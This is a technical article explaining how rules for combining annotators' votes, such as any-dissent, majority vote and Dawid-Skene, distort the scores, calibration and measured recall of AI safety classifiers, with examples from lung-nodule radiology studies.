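When only a small share *g* of annotators would flag an output, any-dissent multiplies the flag rate by roughly *n*, the number of annotators, because 1 − (1 − *g*)ⁿ is close to *ng* when *ng* is small. If one annotator in 100 would flag the output, the score is 0.03 with three annotators and 0.09 with nine. Majority vote shrinks small probabilities instead, so the same output scores 0.0003 with three annotators.

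If panel sizes vary, an any-dissent score has no single meaning. Suppose half the examples of each kind of text have three votes and the other half have nine. If 10% of annotators would flag a text, it scores 0.44. Someone who assumed three votes throughout would convert that score to a flag rate of 18%, and someone who assumed nine would get 6%.

The problem is worse when panel size depends on the topic. In the earlier example, where medical answers get nine votes and cooking answers get three, a score of 0.27 corresponds to a flag rate of 3.4% on a medical answer and 10% on a cooking answer.

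### How majority labels stretch the scores

Majority labels push a classifier's scores towards 0 and 1. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2026) calculates by how much for logistic regression, which adds up an item's weighted features to get its log-odds. In the paper's basic model, each of *m* annotators votes independently, with probabilities given by those log-odds.

A regression fitted to the individual votes recovers the correct weights, so its scores are calibrated to the flag rate. A regression fitted to majority labels gets the weights in the right proportions but makes them all too large, by a factor that grows with √*m*. If the features follow a normal distribution, their formulas imply that for large panels

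$$\text{log-odds from majority labels}\approx 0.91\sqrt{m}\times\text{log-odds of a flag}.$$

With nine annotators the factor is about 2.7, so a text scores about 0.09 if 30% of annotators would flag it and about 0.91 if 70% would. Both regressions place the 0.5 boundary correctly, so testing accuracy at that threshold might not reveal the difference.

Fitting to individual votes also estimates the boundary more precisely than fitting to majority labels. Going from one vote per item to 16 cuts the variance of the estimate by a factor of 16 if the regression uses every vote, but only by about four if it uses the majority label. Majority labels lose information because they are nearly certain in advance unless an item splits the annotators almost evenly.

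The advantage of using individual votes depends on the regression model being right. If annotators follow different curves, or the regression assumes the wrong one, adding annotators eventually stops improving the boundary estimated from individual votes. The estimate from majority labels keeps improving at its slower rate, so Cheng and colleagues consider it more robust. This robustness applies only to the boundary's location, and the majority-label scores are still stretched by a factor that grows with √*m*.

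Their theorems do not cover any-dissent because they assume that an item on the boundary is equally likely to get either label. With three annotators, any-dissent labels an output unsafe 88% of the time if half of all annotators would flag it. With *n* annotators, any-dissent adds about ln *n* to the log-odds when flags are rare and multiplies the log-odds by about *n* when nearly everyone flags an output, so no single multiplier describes the distortion.

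One of their results is that a builder cannot recover the correct scale from majority labels alone without knowing both the panel size and the curve that relates features to votes, because different combinations of the two produce identical data. Any-dissent has a similar problem, since three annotators with a flag rate of 10% and nine with a flag rate of 3.4% both produce an "unsafe" label 27% of the time. A dataset that publishes only final labels should therefore at least state how many votes each label is based on.

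### Birds and disputed images

Cheng and colleagues tested the theory on BlueBirds, a set of 108 photographs of two similar-looking bird species, with labels from 39 online workers for each photograph. They extracted features with an existing image model and fitted both kinds of regression using between one and 35 labels per photograph, repeating the experiment 100 times. Both regressions made fewer mistakes with more labels, but the one fitted to individual votes was more accurate and better calibrated.

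The test somewhat favours regression on individual votes, because the researchers compared predicted probabilities with the share of workers who chose each species, which is what that regression tries to predict. Someone who wanted the probability of the correct species would need a different comparison.

The results were similar on 441 everyday images where at most 90% of annotators agreed. On all 10,000 images, most of which had unanimous labels, the two methods performed almost equally well. For safety data, this suggests that individual votes matter most for borderline outputs and very little for clear cases such as blatant abuse or ordinary recipes.

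### Converting a score back

A builder with an any-dissent classifier can try to undo the effect of the rule. If annotators' mistakes have nothing to do with the text, rearranging the earlier noise formula gives *q*, the probability that the output is unsafe. If annotators vote independently on a given text, rearranging the any-dissent formula gives *g*, the flag rate:

$$q=\frac{\text{score}-F}{S-F},\qquad g=1-(1-\text{score})^{1/n}.$$

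In the running example, a score of 0.27 converts to either a 15% chance that the output is unsafe or a flag rate of 10%. These are estimates of different things, so the builder has to decide which one the operator needs.

Both conversions can go wrong. The formula for *q* is sensitive to the labels' false-flag rate at low scores, where safety teams often set their thresholds. A score of 0.15 converts to 0.9% if that rate is 14.3%, but to 3.4% if it is 12%. Small differences between high scores have a large effect on *g*. With three annotators, 0.99 converts to 78% and 0.999 to 90%, and few classifiers' scores are precise enough to distinguish the two reliably. If the annotators always copied one another, the score would already equal the flag rate, and the formula for *g* would wrongly convert 0.27 to 10%.

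Recalibrating on held-out votes avoids these assumptions. The builder collects individual votes on outputs that the classifier hasn't seen, then fits a curve that converts the classifier's scores into flag rates. *Temperature scaling*, the simplest version, divides the log-odds by one number. It suits majority labels, whose main effect in Cheng and colleagues' model is to multiply the log-odds. But it can't correct any-dissent scores, because it leaves 0.5 unchanged, and with three annotators a score of 0.5 should become 0.21. Those scores need a curve that also shifts the log-odds.

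### Adjusting a finished classifier

Recalibration may achieve nearly as much as retraining. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 9,553 Instagram comments that at least three of five annotators considered cyberbullying. The task was to predict how annotators' votes would split between mild, moderate and severe. All five annotators chose the same level on only 4.1% of the comments.

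They measured the squared distance between the predicted and actual shares, known as the Brier score, for which lower is better.

| Classifier | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 |
| Same classifier after temperature scaling, using majority labels | 0.182 |
| Same classifier after fitting a 12-parameter curve to the vote shares | 0.144 |
| Trained on the vote shares, then adjusted with the same kind of curve | 0.137 |
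| Estimated best possible score with five votes per comment | 0.069 |

Adjusting the existing classifier achieved about 96% of the improvement from 0.294 to 0.137. Most of that gain came from temperature scaling, which used no information about how the votes split, so the classifier's main fault was overconfidence.

Temperature scaling also produced most of the improvement on two other datasets. On a dataset of irony, it closed 63% of the gap between the original classifier and the best possible score, and adding training on the vote shares raised this to 67%. On a dataset of abuse directed at chatbots, temperature scaling closed only 27% of the gap, and adding training on the vote shares raised this to 32%.

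Fitting the 12-parameter curve to one held-out vote per comment worked as well as fitting it to all five, because the curve describes the whole dataset rather than any single comment. A safety team could therefore collect one vote on each of many outputs instead of paying for a full panel on each.

The original classifiers learned from majority labels, so the study doesn't show that the same recalibration would work for an any-dissent classifier. Both before and after recalibration, the classifier's uncertainty distinguished contested comments from clear ones barely better than chance.

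Predicting disagreement separately may help with that. In *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024) trained a classifier to predict both whether a comment was toxic and how much annotators would disagree about it. They report that this improved the calibration of the toxicity scores. Moderators can also set the level of predicted disagreement at which a person reviews the comment.

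A calibrated score can still fit some groups better than others. On the irony dataset, men's and women's majority verdicts differed on 26% of items. Training on the pooled votes brought the predictions closer to both groups' votes, but they were still closer to the men's by about the same amount as before.

### When Dawid-Skene posteriors are too confident

Dawid-Skene posteriors are convenient soft labels because they are already probabilities. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, simulated annotators labelled images, and classifiers trained on the most probable labels under Dawid-Skene made fewer mistakes than those trained on majority labels. Training on the posteriors reduced mistakes further, and training on individual votes produced the fewest. However, the simulated annotators erred independently on any given image, and the experiment did not measure calibration.

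The posteriors become overconfident when votes carry less information than the model assumes, as in the earlier example of annotators who share half their judgements. A classifier trained on those posteriors would learn the same errors.

Disputes about the policy can have a similar effect, especially with many votes. Suppose 25 annotators with the running example's error rates judge an output. If eight flag it, the posterior is 0.07%; if 11 do, it is 99.7%. Neither figure is justified if they disagree because the policy doesn't settle the case. A soft label equal to the share of annotators who flag the output would be 0.32 or 0.44, which at least preserves the disagreement.

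Small datasets can produce extreme posteriors too, as in the earlier example with four outputs. Before training, a builder can ask an expert to check a sample of outputs with posteriors above 0.9. If only three-quarters of them are unsafe, the soft labels need adjusting.

Even correct posteriors can lead to miscalibrated scores for particular kinds of text. Here, the classifier's scores are underconfident in both directions. Because Dawid-Skene ignores the text, a kind of text that is always unsafe gets an average soft label of 0.80 in the running example, and one that is unsafe half the time gets 0.40. The average over the whole dataset is still right. Joint training, which Raykar and colleagues proposed, addresses this because it also uses the text.

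### Measuring calibration when people disagree

Researchers usually measure calibration by the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. They sort test items into bins by the classifier's confidence in its verdict, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\right|.$$

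Here *n*_b is the number of items in bin *b* and *N* is the total. A verdict counts as right if it matches the reference label, which is often a majority vote. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that measuring calibration against a majority vote makes no sense for items on which people inherently disagree.

Suppose 30% of people would flag each of 1,000 outputs, and a classifier scores every output 0.3, which amounts to a "safe" verdict with 70% confidence. If the majority of a very large panel sets the reference labels, every output is labelled safe. The classifier is then right 100% of the time at 70% confidence, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 30 percentage points. A classifier that scored every output 0 would have an ECE of zero, even though its scores would show none of the disagreement.

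If three annotators labelled each output, the first classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) would be about 8 points under majority vote and 36 under any-dissent. With one randomly chosen annotator per output, it would be close to zero.

Baan and colleagues showed the problem on ChaosNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They propose comparing the classifier's probabilities with the human votes on each item. They measure whether the classifier matches how often people chose each answer, how the answers rank by votes, and how uncertain people were overall.

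The objection is weaker when a detailed policy determines the correct label, because there is little reason to want a classifier that predicts how often annotators make mistakes. ECE is then a reasonable measure, as long as careful readers set the reference labels. Most safety test sets probably contain both items that a policy settles and items that it doesn't, so a single ECE mixes errors in the classifier's confidence with disagreement among people.

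### How well calibrated safety classifiers are

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine safety classifiers on 12 public datasets and found them generally overconfident. The lowest average expected calibration error was 14.4% on user prompts and 11.4% on responses. Several classifiers made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence.

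Newer classifiers are not consistently better. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured 13 models on seven benchmarks. These are some of their results:

| Classifier | Average ECE | Lowest on any benchmark | Highest on any benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | 1.9% | 16.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 2.5% | 26.6% |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 2.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7% | 3.4% | 27.1% |
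| Qwen3Guard, largest version | 13.8% | 3.2% | 26.9% |

LLaDA-Guard, the best model on average, is the researchers' own. It compares how well the text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe" rather than predicting a label directly. The researchers also trained it to reconstruct the text, which may reduce its reliance on a few alarming words.

The range of each classifier's ECE is more striking than the differences between the classifiers' averages. All five were best calibrated on the same set of responses, and WildGuard was worst calibrated on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. So a classifier's average ECE is a poor guide to how much to trust its scores on a particular kind of text.

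Some of the error may come from mismatched definitions rather than poor classification. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe. If a benchmark labels that content safe, the classifier looks overconfident even when it correctly predicts that its developers would call the content unsafe or controversial.

Llama Guard models have also remained poorly calibrated on BeaverTails. Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 32% for Llama Guard 3 on responses from this benchmark, and Lek and colleagues measured 27%. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training for robustness to rewording greatly improved the calibration of Llama Guard models, but the larger version's ECE on BeaverTails was still 23–25% after this training.

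Simple overconfidence is easier to correct. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked six general-purpose models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to judge about 1,400 items. Fitting one temperature for each model reduced its ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts. On items without direct overlap between training and test data, four dedicated safety classifiers had an average ECE of 13%, compared with 20.5% for the general-purpose models.

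A classifier with a low ECE can still be unsafe to use. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest ECEs in Hu's test, at 12.7%, but missed 54% of the harmful items. An overall ECE can also obscure a large difference between harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, because it confidently flagged most of both.

About half of Hu's test items were harmful. If a classifier is calibrated on such a balanced set, a score of 0.9 corresponds to about a 32% chance of harm in traffic where only 5% of outputs are unsafe, assuming the same kinds of safe and unsafe content. A builder should recalibrate on a sample of real traffic or, at that 5% rate, divide the score's odds by 19.

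Recalibration may do little for classifiers that reason before giving a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared two versions of a classifier for text and images. The label-only version had an ECE of 4.3%, which fitting a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. The reasoning version gave 99.8% of items a score of practically 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when limited to flagging 1% of harmless items.

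## How the rule used on the test set changes the measured results

Recall and precision compare a classifier's decisions with reference labels, and those labels also come from annotators' votes. Combining the test votes by a different rule therefore changes the results, even if the classifier stays the same.

### One classifier, several scores

In *DisaBench*, two annotators, both with lived experience of disability, judged each chatbot response. Both called about 67 responses harmful and 315 safe. They disagreed on 143, which went to a fifth rater, who judged 57 of them harmful. The harmful share is 13% if both annotators must agree, 24% after the fifth rater's decisions, and 40% under the any-dissent rule.

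A hypothetical classifier flags 90% of the responses that both annotators called harmful, 5% of those that both called safe, and half of the disputed ones, regardless of how the fifth rater judged them. It flags about 148 responses in total.

| Reference rule | Harmful responses | Measured recall | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only if both annotators agree | 67 | 90% | 41% |
| Fifth rater settles disputes | 124 | 72% | 60% |
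| Any-dissent | 210 | 63% | 89% |
| Test set without the disputed responses | 67 | 90% | 79% |

Applying the any-dissent rule to the test set lowers measured recall because it counts all 143 disputed responses as harmful, and the classifier flags only half of them. Measured precision rises because every flagged disputed response now counts as correct. Training on any-dissent labels raises the classifier's scores on disputed content, so it flags more of that content and may catch more of the responses that are truly harmful. A team that switched both its training and test labels to any-dissent could therefore build a classifier with higher true recall and still report lower recall.

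The last row looks good on both measures only because the hardest cases are missing.

The fifth rater's decisions may also be wrong. That person had tested AI systems for failures but had no lived experience of disability, and flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose experience matched the topic. If 80 of the disputed responses were harmful instead of 57, the invented classifier's recall and precision would both be 68%. The choice of rule matters less for the two real classifiers that the *DisaBench* team tried, which caught 1% and 2% of the harmful responses and would probably score badly under any rule.

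### How label errors distort recall

If the classifier and the reference labels err independently, given the true label, measured recall has a simple form. Let *r* be the classifier's true recall, *f* the share of safe outputs it flags, and *L* the share of "unsafe" reference labels that are right. Then

$$\text{measured recall}=L\,r+(1-L)\,f.$$

This rearranges formulas that Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) derived for medical tests in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*. The classifier should flag the wrongly labelled items only at its false-alarm rate, so they lower the average.

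Suppose a classifier catches 90% of unsafe outputs and flags 5% of safe ones. In the running example, 87% of majority vote's "unsafe" labels are right, so the classifier's measured recall is 79%. Only 27% of any-dissent's "unsafe" labels are right, so measured recall drops to 28%. With nine annotators, it would drop to 16%. *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015) found the same problem with medical references that count a patient as ill if any test is positive.

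The distortion also depends on how common unsafe outputs are. If they made up 20% of the test set instead of 5%, the three-annotator any-dissent figure would be 59%. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (2018) warns that such estimates may not be comparable between studies for this reason, and recommends latent class models, which include Dawid-Skene.

A tester could follow that advice by treating the classifier as another annotator and using the model to estimate its sensitivity and specificity directly. With two human votes per item, as in *DisaBench*, the classifier would be the third annotator the model needs. But the estimates would be too favourable if the classifier had learned the humans' mistakes. Subtil and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models with different assumptions about shared errors fitted the data equally well but gave different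 accuracy estimates.

### Who decides what is a nodule

*Assessment of Radiologist Performance in the Detection of Lung Nodules* (2009) measured the effect on radiologists' scores. Four chest radiologists independently marked nodules at least 3 mm across on 25 CT scans. The researchers then scored each radiologist against the combined marks of the other three.

| A lesion counts as a nodule if | Average number of nodules | Average sensitivity | False positives per scan |
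|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three marked it | 83 | 51% | 0.33 |
| At least two marked it | 47 | 67% | 0.79 |
| All three marked it | 20 | 83% | 1.39 |

One radiologist marked 63 lesions. Under the any-reader rule, these included 50 of 78 nodules, so 79% of the marks counted as correct. Under the unanimous rule, they included all 15 nodules, but only 24% of the marks counted as correct. The averages come from only four people, one of whom marked far fewer lesions than the others, and there were no tissue samples to show which rule was closest to the truth.

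A statistical model can also supply the ground truth. Ross, Miller and colleagues (2007), in *An analysis of early studies released by the Lung Imaging Database Consortium*, combined radiologists' outlines of each nodule by union, intersection and STAPLE, which, like Dawid-Skene, estimates the truth and the readers' accuracy together.

The best rule may depend on why the readers disagree. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) compared the labels that two separate panels of three radiologists gave the same 1,100 chest X-rays. For fractures, agreement between the panels (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.75 under the any-reader rule and 0.64 under majority vote. For cloudy patches in the lungs, it was 0.43 under the any-reader rule and 0.62 under majority vote.

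Fractures are easy to miss, but when the radiologists discussed their disagreements, the others nearly always accepted a fracture that only one had seen. Disputes about fluid in the lungs were mostly about how much fluid should count, and most ended with the label "absent". Duggan and colleagues therefore recommend the any-reader rule for findings that people tend to miss, and an agreed threshold followed by discussion for findings that are a matter of degree. By analogy, a flag from a single annotator might be a good reference label for a coded slur but a poor one for a history lesson that quotes slurs.

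Panels that agree can still miss the same cases. Even after discussion, the panels weren't interchangeable. One still reported 25 to 66 more positive images than the other for every finding except fractures.

### Training and testing with the same rule

A team that trains on any-dissent labels may want to test on them too, because they reflect the team's standard. The earlier hypothetical set of 10,000 outputs shows the problem with this. Both classifiers flag the 400 blatantly unsafe outputs, but only the any-dissent classifier flags the 400 borderline ones, of which 100 are unsafe. The table gives both classifiers' scores if three new annotators of the same kind supply the test votes.

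| Classifier trained on | Reference labels | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-dissent | True labels | 100% | 63% | 77 |
| Any-dissent | Any-dissent | 55% | 83% | 66 |
| Any-dissent | Majority | 98% | 60% | 75 |
| Majority | True labels | 80% | 100% | 89 |
| Majority | Any-dissent | 33% | 100% | 50 |
| Majority | Majority | 80% | 99% | 89 |

Each classifier has the higher F1 when the test set is labelled with the same rule as its training data. Under the any-dissent rule, 197 of the any-dissent classifier's 300 false alarms count as correct, because at least one new annotator objected to each of those outputs. If each team tested only with its own rule, the any-dissent team would report a recall of 55% and the majority team 80%, even though the any-dissent classifier catches 100 more unsafe outputs.

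The problem is worse if the system under test helps set the reference labels. *Deep Learning-based Artificial Intelligence Improves Accuracy of Error-prone Lung Nodules* (2022) counted a nodule as real if an AI system and at least three doctors had identified it. Doctors averaged 0.12 false positives per scan with the AI and 0.63 without it. Some of that improvement comes from the labelling rule, because a real nodule that the AI missed counted as a false positive for any doctor who found it.

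Correcting the labels after seeing the classifier's results can cause a subtler bias. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how a safety classifier's developers checked its apparent failures on public benchmarks for labelling errors. The false alarms were overwhelmingly the classifier's own mistakes, so the labelling errors were concentrated among the apparent misses. Reviewing failures is useful for finding such errors, but it can't find items that the classifier and the benchmark both got wrong.

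Medical researchers call this *discrepant analysis*. Subtil and colleagues report that most writers on the method reject it and that the US Food and Drug Administration considers it inappropriate for estimating a test's accuracy, although their own calculations favoured it in some situations. In the running example, suppose a perfect reviewer rechecks every output on which the classifier and the majority label disagree. The classifier misses 50 unsafe outputs and majority vote misses 52. If the classifier and majority vote make independent errors, measured recall is 91%, close to the true 90%. But if all 50 are among the 52, the reviewer never sees them, and measured recall is 100%.

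### A fair comparison

To compare the two labelling rules fairly, researchers would train one classifier on any-dissent labels and another on Dawid-Skene labels, with both sets of labels derived from the same outputs and votes. They would then evaluate both classifiers on the same test set. Its labels should come from people who supplied none of the training votes, apply a detailed policy and don't know either classifier's predictions.

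Those people also need to read some outputs that nobody flagged. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) accepted 20,133 labels on which three models agreed and sent the other 12,327 items to human experts. This saves a lot of reading, but harm that all three models missed stays labelled "safe", and a classifier that also misses it is not marked wrong. A random sample of unflagged outputs would reveal some of this harm, but in the earlier example of annotators who share half their judgements, 1,000 such outputs would contain only about six harmful ones, too few to estimate recall precisely.

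Test sets should keep the individual votes alongside the final label so that testers can report results separately for each number of flags. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents notice and avoid risks, stores its final labels separately from the annotators' own. Across its three kinds of judgement, 165 items had unanimous votes, 67 had a majority and 11 were tied. Testers could calculate the invented classifier's scores on *DisaBench* under any-dissent or unanimity from its three flagging rates (90%, 50% and 5%) and the number of responses in each group.

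Testers should also split the disputed responses by their final verdict. Suppose a second classifier flags 80% of the disputed responses that the fifth rater judged harmful and 30% of those judged safe, and otherwise matches the first. It flags almost exactly as many disputed responses as the first, so the two classifiers get the same scores as each other under any-dissent, and also under unanimity. But against the fifth rater's labels, the second has a recall of 85% and a precision of 72%, compared with 72% and 60% for the first.

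Larger datasets can preserve disagreement by recording it as graded levels. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran three existing safety classifiers on requests and responses about images. One classifier can give three verdicts and the others two, which makes 12 combinations. The team sorted these into five levels, from "safe core" to "unsafe core", and used two other datasets to check that the share of unsafe items rose with each level. Only items with unanimous verdicts can be placed in the two extreme levels. When people compared 1,000 pairs of items from different levels, they judged the higher-level item riskier in 71% of pairs, the lower-level item riskier in 11%, and the two tied in 18%.

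A tester could use these levels to see whether a classifier fails on clear cases or disputed ones. But the levels record disagreement among three classifiers, which may differ from disagreement among people. The team's 5,000-item test set also comes from the same labelling process as its training data, so a high score on it partly reflects how well a new classifier imitates the original three. The team's results on other groups' benchmarks are better evidence of accuracy.

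Recall figures are comparable only at equal false-alarm rates, because changing the labelling rule can have the same effect as changing the threshold. *Deep learning for the detection of benign and malignant pulmonary nodules* (2023) measured sensitivity at seven preset rates, from one false positive per eight scans to eight per scan. A safety team could similarly use separate data to set each classifier's threshold so that it flags 1% of the outputs reviewers judged safe, then compare recall, and repeat at 0.1% and 5%. If the any-dissent classifier's advantage disappears, lowering the other classifier's threshold would have had the same effect. If the advantage remains, the any-dissent labels trained the classifier to recognise something that the other one missed.

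The nodule study also counted detections as neither right nor wrong if they matched nodules of uncertain status. Testers can reasonably do the same for outputs that the policy doesn't clearly classify, as long as they report how many they set aside and how often each classifier flagged them.

Measuring calibration also requires specifying the event that the scores are meant to predict, such as the reviewers' final verdict or a flag from a randomly drawn annotator. Both classifiers' scores should be recalibrated in the same way on separate data before the test, because their training labels described different events.
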